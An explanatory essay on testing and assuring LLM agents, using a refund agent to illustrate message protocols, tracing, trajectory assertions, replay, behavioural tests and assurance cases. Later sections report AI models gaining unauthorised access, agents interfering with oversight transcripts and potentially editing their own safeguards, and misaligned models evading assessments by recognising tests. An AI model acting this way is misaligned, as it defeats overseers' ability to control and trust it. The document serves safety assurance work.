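Agents often communicate in ordinary prose, which programs find hard to check. Ma and colleagues therefore propose the Agent Interaction Communication Language (AICL), in which every message has the form

`[TYPE: CONTENT | METADATA]`

Each message also has a standard binary encoding. AICL is for developers, so customers would go on writing as they do now. These are the main types of message:

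| Type | Purpose | Example in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| HELLO | Opens a session and declares an agent's identity, capabilities and version | The refund agent gives its version |
| QUERY | Requests something from a tool or another agent | Look up order 1001 |
| RESULT | Returns the answer | Price and delivery date |
| FACT | States known information | The policy allows 30 days |
| PLAN | Lists steps and their order | Look up the order, then decide |
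| ERROR | Reports a failure with a code | The payment provider timed out |
| MEMORY.STORE, MEMORY.RECALL | Saves or retrieves information within a stated scope | A summary of an earlier case |
| COORD.DELEGATE | Gives a subtask to another agent or tool | Ask a second agent to inspect a photo |
| REASONING.START, STEP, COMPLETE | Marks stages of reasoning | Compare the two dates |

The metadata gives each message an identifier (`id`), a timestamp (`ts`), the protocol version (`ver`) and a conversation identifier (`cid`). `ctx` identifies the message's context, which helps keep tests separate, and `space` gives the kind of task. `model_version` identifies the model, `conf` gives its reported confidence, and `priors` lists any probabilities it assumes. A reply also needs `of`, the identifier of the message it answers. Reasoning traces, cost, latency, signatures and attested capabilities are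 optional.

Take the customer who asked for her money back 45 days after her headphones arrived. The agent's order lookup might look like this:

```
[QUERY: tool:look_up_order{order:"1001"}
 | id:u!q1, ts:t(2026-04-17T10:02:11Z), ver:"1.2.0",
   cid:u!conv58, ctx:[u!conv58], model_version:"refund-model-3",
   conf:0.97, priors:{}, space:"refunds"]

[RESULT: {data:{item:"headphones", price_usd:180,
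                delivered:"2026-03-03"},
          schema:"tool:look_up_order/1"}
 | id:u!r1, of:u!q1, ts:t(2026-04-17T10:02:12Z), ver:"1.2.0",
   cid:u!conv58, ctx:[u!conv58], model_version:"refund-model-3",
   conf:1.0, priors:{}, space:"refunds"]
```

Suppose the next message in the log is the mistake, a QUERY to the payment tool for $180. To make a test, the retailer retrieves every message with this `cid` up to the RESULT above and gives them to the new version of the agent in a fresh context. The test fails if the agent then sends a QUERY to the payment tool and passes if it refuses or hands the case to an employee. Because the log contains the delivery date, the test doesn't depend on the current contents of the order database.

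The design still needs a fuller specification. It requires a `conf` field, but a model's confidence has no obvious meaning for the result of a database lookup. Ma and colleagues' example, a weather query, omits several compulsory fields, including the `cid` that the replay relies on.

### Retrieving a run and repeating it

Ma and colleagues say that AICL lets testers retrieve past runs and replay them exactly. This is true of the recorded messages, which a program can reread any number of times, but not of the model that produced them if the retailer rents that model from a supplier.

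The compulsory fields do not include the temperature or the random seed. Adding both would still not guarantee the same output, because a seed fixes only the random choice between words. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how small differences in a supplier's arithmetic arise, drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab. A supplier's server processes the retailer's requests in a batch with those of other customers, and the retailer cannot control who else is using the server. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order can affect the total. In common double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

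Such small differences matter most when the model assigns similar probabilities to different outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how the probabilities that models assign to words or word fragments vary with hardware and batch size. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Refund decisions that could easily go either way are therefore among the hardest to repeat and among those the retailer has most reason to test.

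*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that suppliers may also replace a model without changing its name. A `model_version` taken from that name may therefore not identify the model. According to the paper, special software can make repeated runs bit-for-bit identical, though this has drawbacks. A company that runs its own model could use such software, but the retailer has to run the model several times from the recorded starting point and report how often it pays.

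A different problem with the confidence field, which Ma and colleagues list among the features that allow automatic verdicts, is that agents' stated confidence can be badly calibrated, as it was in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. The retailer would have to correct the scores first. If people check 400 decisions with a stated confidence of about 0.9 and find 280 correct, the retailer should read 0.9 as 0.7, and it should repeat the check whenever the model changes. Even then, a test that passes any decision with high confidence relies on the agent's assessment of its own work.

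A signature can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it afterwards, but the message may still be false.

Ma and colleagues report no experiment with AICL. They say developers can easily integrate it with current agent frameworks, but give no implementation to support this. No later version, implementation or evaluation seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The *aicl protocol* (2026) project, which released version 1.0.0 of a message language in February, seems to be unrelated. Its messages have a different structure, with fields for actors, intent and object.

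### Tracing standards already in use

Message languages for software agents are much older than LLMs. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes KQML, from the early 1990s, which already had message types such as "ask" and "tell". *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) presents one of AICL's newer rivals, a protocol that the standards body Ecma International has adopted. AICL's metadata for testing distinguishes it from the others, but developers can get much of that metadata from tracing.

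A trace is a record of how software handled a request, divided into timed steps called spans. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for traces. Its conventions for AI agents define a span for each agent invocation, model call and tool call. The table compares AICL's fields with those in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Information | AICL | OpenTelemetry agent span |
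|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Compulsory identifier | Identifier, when available |
| Model | One version field | Model requested and model that replied |
| Sampling settings | No named field | Seed, temperature and others |
| Resources | Optional cost and latency | Tokens used, start and end times |
| Text of messages | In every message | Only if the developer opts in |
| Confidence | Compulsory | No named field |
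| Signature | Optional | No named field |

OpenTelemetry's sampling settings are more useful for repeating a run than AICL's confidence score. But recording the text of messages is optional in OpenTelemetry because the text may contain personal data. A retailer that keeps the defaults may find after an incident that its trace shows when the agent called the model but not what the customer wrote.

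Tracing is also easier to adopt because it records what agents and tools already do, whereas AICL requires every component to use the new language or a translator. A language model used as the translator can make mistakes. For example, it might drop the "not" from "do not refund", so that the log records the opposite of the actual instruction.

*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on accounting for the costs of agents, reports that the conventions now cover agents, workflows and tool connections made through the Model Context Protocol, but still have the status "Development". Traces can also be fragmented in practice. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached.

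No format guarantees that a log contains what a tester needs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) and *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) both distinguish recording evidence in a standard way from recording enough evidence to explain a failure. A correctly formatted record of the $180 payment is little help if it omits the version of the refund policy that the agent read.

### Assertions about trajectories

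Developers who have traces often don't use them in tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* observes that tracing platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse are usually separate from test frameworks such as PyTest. A developer may notice in a trace that the agent skipped the order lookup, repair the prompt, and never write a test for it. The article wants assertions about trajectories to become a normal part of the test suite, and says that the tools for this should provide four things:

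- stand-ins for tools that reproduce the effect of a tool's description on the model, as well as the tool's answers
- assertions about how results are distributed over repeated runs
- replay that is deterministic enough for regression testing
- a connection to tracing data, so that trajectory checks run with the other tests

If a test replaces a real tool with a stand-in that returns the right answers but has a shorter description, the model may choose a different tool.

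*AgentTrustCI* (2026) shows how such an assertion can work. Its checker first looks for forbidden calls and forbidden repetitions. It then compares the names of the tools that the agent called with an expected sequence. In strict mode the two must match exactly, while in relaxed mode the expected calls must appear in order but others may come between them. For the late headphones, the retailer could write this case:

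```
request:               45 days after delivery, hospital story
forbidden calls:       issue_refund
calls not to repeat:   hand_over
expected sequence:     look_up_order, hand_over
mode:                  relaxed
```

Four possible runs would then get these verdicts:

| What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Looked up the order, read the policy, handed over | Pass |
| Looked up the order, issued a refund, handed over | Fail, forbidden call |
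| Handed over, then looked up the order | Fail, expected sequence missing |
| Looked up another customer's order, handed over | Pass |

Strict mode would reject the first run just because the agent read the policy. The last verdict is wrong because the checker does not test whether the data passed from one call to the next makes sense. The checker also can't handle calls that run at the same time. Since the agent's behaviour varies, the retailer might run the case 50 times and require that no run include a forbidden payment and that at least 45 follow the expected sequence.

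*AgenTest* (2026) derives assertions from business rules instead of a single expected path. It separates obligations, prohibitions, permissions and rules about sequence. Besides the sequence of calls, programs can check their arguments and the state of objects, which could catch the lookup of another customer's order. A language model judges whether rules about conversation, such as "explain the reason for a refusal", were followed, and must support its verdict with quotations from the trace. If the quotations don't appear there, the verdict stays undecided.

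Testers also need to say whether a rule covers what the agent tries to do or what happens. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) separates proposed calls from executed ones when organising evidence for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the agent asks for $900 and the payment tool refuses, the agent has broken the rule even though the system as a whole has complied with it. A software tester might record a pass and a safety evaluator a failure. The retailer should probably keep both results, because the agent may have another way to pay out money without such a limit.

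*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* argues for this approach but does not test it. The fullest example comes from engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. Besides their drivers' helpline agent, they tested one that diagnoses faults in cloud services. They checked that it consulted a description of the system before reading error logs, because similar errors can come from several services. They also gave it prepared tool outputs with a planted cause and checked whether it found the cause. The engineers say the tests made diagnosis faster, but they did not measure the difference against development without such tests.

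Assertions also need good rules to start from, and finding those rules may be harder than checking them. Of the five development stages that Ge and colleagues reviewed, requirements had the smallest share of research contributions.

### Replaying an incident through repaired code

The third item on the list, replay for regression testing, has more direct evidence. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's run at its "boundaries", the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. A tester can then replay the run with some boundaries live and the others returning their recorded outputs, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

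In one of the six test incidents, the model requests a refund using the order identifier as the amount, for example $1,001 for order 1001. The test supplies this recorded request to the repaired payment tool, which runs live, and checks that the tool's new cap blocks the payment. If the tester instead replayed the recording at every boundary, the payment tool would never run, and the test would show the old unsafe payment whether or not the cap existed.

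In all six incidents, cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit. The version with everything recorded failed all three. Chawla and Koul then made 192 mutants of the repaired tools. Cut-point tests killed 51 of them, and the fully recorded version killed none.

No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through, but these recordings could not have killed 110 of the 141 survivors. Each recording contains only one input, so testing a refund of $1,001 does not show whether the cap works at exactly $200. The retailer still needs boundary tests alongside its recorded incidents.

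The experiment is small, with only three steps per incident, and Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together. They also used a simulated model, so the perfect repeatability they report doesn't show whether tests with a hosted model would be repeatable. Even with a real model, this test would hold the model's request fixed, so a pass would show that the new code blocks that request but not that a new prompt would stop the model from making it.

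*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, instead uses replay to reconstruct the final state of the environment. It executes the recorded tool calls again, then has a program check the resulting state. This makes the verdict repeatable without running the agent's model again.

### Changing one thing in the environment

A trajectory assertion checks for behaviour that somebody has already thought of, whereas Cherep and colleagues are more interested in strategies that testers have not yet identified. They point out that two agents can reach the same score in different ways. In one of their examples, one customer-service agent asks questions and works out a solution, while another immediately offers a full refund, and both customers say they are satisfied.

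They state the problem formally. Let π_A and π_B be the two agents' policies, meaning the ways they choose actions. M is the evaluation metric, here customer satisfaction, and φ is a property that the tester cares about, such as whether the agent examines claims. If

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a measure B, calculated from trajectories, such that

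φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) implies B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

A measure that gave every agent a different value would satisfy the condition without providing any information about φ. To be useful, B must also stay the same, or nearly the same, when φ is the same.

Suppose two versions of the refund agent each satisfy 95% of customers. To compare their strategies, the retailer creates three damage complaints about the same $180 headphones, delivered ten days ago. Only the evidence differs. It runs each complaint 100 times with a simulated customer, which takes 600 conversations for the two versions. The results here are invented:

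| Evidence | Version A: questions asked, refunds | Version B: questions asked, refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of broken headphones | 0.3, 97% | 0.1, 99% |
| No photo | 2.1, 62% | 0.1, 98% |
| Photo of a different product | 1.8, 4% | 0.1, 97% |

Version B pays nearly everybody without looking at the evidence. The satisfaction score would not have shown this if most complaints in the original test came with a good photo. Cherep and colleagues suggest a similar test, which measures how conversation length changes with the difficulty of the complaint.

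The method resembles a metamorphic test, but the tester can change anything in the environment, including web pages, prices and other agents, and looks at how the agent acts as well as what it decides. It also borrows from experiments in psychology. Because only the photo changes, the tester can attribute the difference to the evidence, which they could not do by reading a sample of past conversations.

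One could object that the retailer only needed a better metric. A final-state check for unjustified refunds would also have caught Version B if the test set had included the third complaint. Cherep and colleagues reply to a related objection by pointing out that somebody must identify a property before it can be turned into an objective. Behavioural tests are therefore most useful for discovering what to measure. Once the retailer knows that some versions ignore evidence, an ordinary check takes less effort.

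Their position paper reports no new experiments. Its best evidence is earlier work by Cherep and others, who intercepted the pages of a shopping site and changed prices, ratings, nudges and user profiles one at a time. AI agents reacted far more strongly than people to all of these signals. The paper also cites research on robot control in which a controller that used only full power or none scored as well as conventional controllers. Such abrupt switching could damage a real machine, but the score did not reflect this.

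These results show that controlled variation can reveal differences that scores miss, but not that companies using it release safer agents. The tester still has to decide which reactions are faults, since a shopping agent ought to respond to prices. Each added factor also multiplies the number of conversations. Adding two tones of voice and four languages to the refund test would raise it from 600 conversations to 4,800.

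### Comparing the proposals

| | AICL and the four strategies | Trajectory assertions | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit under test | Messages and chains of queries and results | A run, or a set of repeated runs | The agent in an environment that the tester varies |
| Metric | Valid structure, judged meaning, confidence, latency | Share of runs that satisfy the assertions | Change in behaviour when one factor changes |
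| Lifecycle | Before release, with production logs feeding regression tests | Before release, then alerts and sampled reviews in use | Mainly before release, with new studies of deployed agents |

All three proposals go beyond the single input sample and the isolated model that Ma and colleagues criticise. They are mostly compatible, because a behavioural test can use OpenTelemetry traces as its data and trajectory assertions as part of its measure. But they are weak as a combination of the two fields because none includes a method for choosing which attacks to try or when to stop. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that only 7 to 8% of tests in open-source agent projects address requirements such as security, privacy and performance. Developers could adopt trajectory assertions and still write nearly all of them about ordinary requests.

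The $900 refund paid in five parts shows how the proposals differ in use. An AICL log would contain five valid queries for $180 each, which a reader could easily find, but the protocol would not flag them. A trajectory assertion that forbids a second payment would catch the problem, but it would also reject the second refund when a customer properly returns two items. In a behavioural test, the retailer could raise the value of the order from $150 to $900, change nothing else, and count the payments. If the count rises once the order passes the $200 limit, the agent is splitting refunds to stay under it. The retailer can then write an assertion about total payments per order and run it after every change.

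## Assurance cases: from test results to a claim about risk

An assertion about total payments per order gives the retailer one more test that passes, but the finance director wants to know whether the refund agent could pay out large sums that nobody approved. She can't answer that broader question with any single test. She needs an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have had to write them for decades.

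### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a claim, which must be precise enough to be proved false. "The agent will not pay out more than $200 on any one order unless an employee has approved it" is precise enough, but "The agent is safe with money" is too vague.

The context states the conditions under which the claim should hold, such as a particular version of the payment tool and sales in US dollars. If the retailer starts selling in euros and the tool compares amounts without converting currencies, it will allow €200 even when that is worth more than $200.

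The evidence includes test results, code reviews and logs. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out because it often seems obvious. For example, "The unit tests of the payment cap pass, so the agent cannot overpay" relies on the unstated assumption that every payment goes through the tested code.

A defeater is a doubt that could defeat the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a bank record of an unapproved $900 refund. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. For example, if the retailer ran its tests on last month's version of the payment tool, the tests no longer show that the current version doesn't overpay, even though nobody has shown that it does.

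Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in dependable computer systems, consider testing insufficient without such an argument. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they write that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the critical properties they require.

### From harms back to tests

Hazard analysis is a way to identify what the assurance case has to cover. It starts with a harm and works back to the events that could cause it, then to the components that should prevent those events. In this example, the harm is that more than $200 leaves the retailer's account for one order without approval.

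| How the money could get out | What should stop it | Test that matters | Unit under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large payment | Cap in the payment tool | Requests for $200.00 and $200.01 | Function |
| Several small payments | Running total for each order | Two payments of $180 | Function with stored data |
| Two simultaneous requests that both read the old total | Lock on the order's record | Many pairs of simultaneous requests | Payment tool and database |
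| A retry after a timeout | Payment provider recognises the repeated request | Simulated timeout | Payment tool and provider |
| Another route, such as store credit | One total that covers every route | Attempt to pay by each tool and password that can move money | Whole system |
| A false claim of approval | Approval must come from an employee's account | Chat messages that invent an approval | Agent and payment tool |

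This procedure selects units and metrics from the top down. Most rows in the table require a pass-or-fail result. The row on simultaneous requests requires repeating the test many times, because the fault depends on timing. No row requires measuring how closely a reply resembles a reference answer or how many neurons the tests activate.

The agent can split a refund into small payments without any component failing. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points to a safety engineering approach called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise from gaps in the specification or from functions that aren't good enough, as well as from component failures. Tests drawn only from the written specification will miss the gaps in it.

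Engineers once used the same reasoning to shape the model itself. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives the example of a model that classifies British road signs, whose requirements follow from those for a self-driving car intended for use in the UK. Engineers can then collect data and train a model to meet them. The retailer, by contrast, rents a finished model that its supplier built with no particular refund policy in mind. It can choose another model or adjust this one, but it has to build many of its requirements into the surrounding software.

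### A case for the refund agent

The retailer now gathers four pieces of evidence for its claim. The results here are invented.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests of the cap | All pass, including those of the running total and of false approvals | The payment tool blocks excess payments, whatever the model requests | Money may leave by another route |
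| Attack evaluation of the model | The model requests a forbidden payment in 90 of 500 attacks (18%) | An estimate of how often the cap will be needed | New attacks may work better |
| System test | No forbidden payment in 2,000 attacks on the whole agent | The cap works when connected to everything else | The test copy may differ from the live system |
| Monitor | A nightly comparison of the payment provider's records with approvals finds all 40 staged violations | Staff will learn of a gap within a day | The money has already gone |

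The cap and its unit tests carry the most weight. A forbidden payment through this tool needs two things to happen: the model has to request it, and the cap has to let it through. Let p be the chance that one attack gets the model to make the request, N the number of independent attacks, and h the chance that the cap has a gap through which such requests would pass. If the gap has nothing to do with how the model behaves, then

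chance of a loss = h · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

With p at 18%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly get the model to make the request, so the chance of a loss is practically equal to h. If h is 1%, so is the chance of a loss. Switching to a model against which only 1% of attacks succeed lowers this to 0.63%. Halving h lowers it to 0.5%, and an afternoon reviewing the payment tool may be enough to do that. Without the cap, h is 1, and the attacker would probably succeed against either model. The 18% is therefore tolerable for this claim with the cap in place, but it would be alarming if the spending limit were only a sentence in the prompt.

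The 2,000 clean runs in the system test are weaker evidence for the cap than they appear, because an attack tests the cap only if the model gives in. If the model gives in as often as it did in the attack evaluation, about 360 of the attacks reach the cap. A model that refused every attack would have produced the same clean result without testing the cap. The retailer should therefore also run the test with the model replaced by a stand-in that always requests too much.

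The monitor runs too late to prevent a loss, but it addresses the main doubt about the unit tests. Because it reads the payment provider's records rather than the agent's log, it can detect card payments that bypass the payment tool. Store credit never appears in those records, so the retailer needs a similar check for it.

This evidence supports only a claim about the size of individual refunds. An attacker who tricks the agent into refunding $200 on each of 500 orders takes $100,000 without exceeding the limit. An assurance case about total losses or leaked addresses would need other safeguards, and a model that gives in to attackers 18% of the time might be unacceptable for that purpose.

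### Safe use of AI or safe AI

The retailer's case hardly depends on whether the model is trustworthy, and Bloomfield and Rushby think assurance should generally aim for this. They distinguish "safe use of AI" from "safe AI" and argue that aligning an opaque model is intractable. Training suppresses harmful outputs only imperfectly, because a model has huge numbers of defects that are each rare. In their view, engineers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and have a separate system check its behaviour while it runs. That system can be conventional software, which engineers understand well enough to trust, or another AI system that differs from the model.

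The approach depends on knowing what the system is for. Engineers can then list the harms it might cause, work out how dependable it needs to be, and arrange several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. The approach suits the refund agent well because, although the agent is mostly a language model, its purpose is narrow.

A general-purpose agent has no fixed use from which to derive hazards. It might answer customers' questions in the morning and rewrite the payment software in the afternoon. Bloomfield and Rushby partly concede this, accepting that correctness is hard to specify or check for such systems and that harm may come from a system's capabilities without any failure, as when it helps someone make a biological weapon.

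More seriously, a capable agent may alter the safeguards themselves. The formula for the refund agent assumed that a gap in the cap was independent of the model's behaviour. If the agent can edit the code that contains the cap, a model that tries to overpay can also create the gap. Then h rises towards 1 in the cases where the retailer needs the cap, so the cap adds little protection.

Agents have already interfered with the records people use to check on them, as some did with their transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent watch another. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor,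 but there may be no such checker for the most capable model.

They would presumably answer that engineers should keep the agent away from its safeguards, since partitioning is one of the principles they want policymakers to require. This is easy for the refund agent, which has no reason to touch the payment tool's code. A coding agent may need that access to do its job.

Barriers also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In assurance-case terms, part of the context was false, so any argument that relied on it also failed.

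Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three of these incidents, and another in AISI's own testing, to failures of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the refund agent, and their principles would have helped with the incidents too. But a case for a general agent also needs evidence about the model, because the agent's behaviour partly determines whether the external safeguards keep working. If alignment is as intractable as Bloomfield and Rushby believe, that part of the case will stay weak. The sensible response is to give the agent less access, since leaving the model out of the argument would not reduce the risk.

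### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a case of this larger kind about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The case rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Others cover the safeguards, the adequacy of the threat modelling, and deliberately engineered misalignment.

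Anthropic's case has no equivalent of the payment cap. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from undetected pervasive misalignment would be mitigated, so its case depends much more on the claims about the models than the retailer's does. Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

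Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

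Their main criticism is an undercutting defeater. They doubted that the assessment would have come out differently if the models had been dangerously misaligned, though they did not find that the models were. If the result would have been the same either way, it is not evidence against dangerous misalignment.

A reader may accept a conclusion and still reject much of the reasoning offered for it. This matters because some reasons stop holding sooner than others. Suppose an auditor has no confidence in the refund agent's cap, but agrees that the agent won't lose large sums because the shop sells nothing that costs more than $50. If the shop starts selling sofas, the auditor no longer has a reason to agree, even if every test of the cap gives the same result as before. Likewise, an argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model.

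It may already be shrinking. METR later reviewed the report's section on automated research and development, with access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. The corresponding section in the February edition had put the risk at "very low", but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

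Jurkovic and colleagues describe the misalignment review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it mainly tests whether the written case is persuasive. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

### Confirmation bias

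People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long raised this objection to safety cases. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is an example. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

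Defenders of assurance cases reply that the author should record the doubts in the case and let outsiders challenge it. Anthropic's report lists limitations, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, but listing a doubt is easier than investigating it. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer of a case about Claude models.

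Preparing evidence for a sceptical reader can reveal gaps in it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases of unauthorised access and found three incidents. It noticed only while assembling material to share with METR that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from evaluations with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

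In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that structured cases are the right priority for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that AI companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible so readers can judge it themselves. Publication would also let companies learn from each other's methods and make it easier to tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

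This is a good argument against treating review of a company's own case as sufficient, but the structure is still useful. A case shows which evidence would change the conclusion, and publishing the evidence lets somebody else argue the opposite. The misalignment review shows why Cotra cares about publication, since readers of the public report could not see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. The retailer could apply both ideas cheaply by giving one employee a week, full access and the task of showing that the agent will pay more than $200 without approval.

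### False precision

A case that ends in a number can look more certain than it is. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is misaligned. An assessment that catches 80% of misaligned models, and never flags an aligned one, finds nothing. The suspicion falls to

0.2 · 0.2 / (0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

If two more assessments of the same quality also find nothing, and their errors are independent, the suspicion that the model is misaligned falls to 0.2%. But a misaligned model that passes the first assessment because it recognises tests may pass the others for the same reason. In the worst case, the suspicion stays at 4.8%, about 24 times higher, even though the list of evidence is the same.

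Using words instead of numbers hides this problem without solving it. Anthropic supports its claim that undetected pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four claims, each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training process itself, and the alignment assessment. Combining several weaker arguments into a stronger one is legitimate if they could fail for different reasons. It is much less convincing if earlier models also looked safe because they recognised the tests.

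The best reply to the objection is to use the numbers to find out which assumptions matter. Nobody can measure the 1% chance of a gap in the retailer's payment cap, and the true figure might be 0.1% or 5%. But at any of these values, the model's 18% hardly matters against a persistent attacker, so the retailer knows to check the cap before paying for a better model. With the three assessments, the result depends mostly on whether their errors are independent, so a fourth of the same kind would add little. The evaluator would learn more from an assessment that the model cannot recognise as a test.
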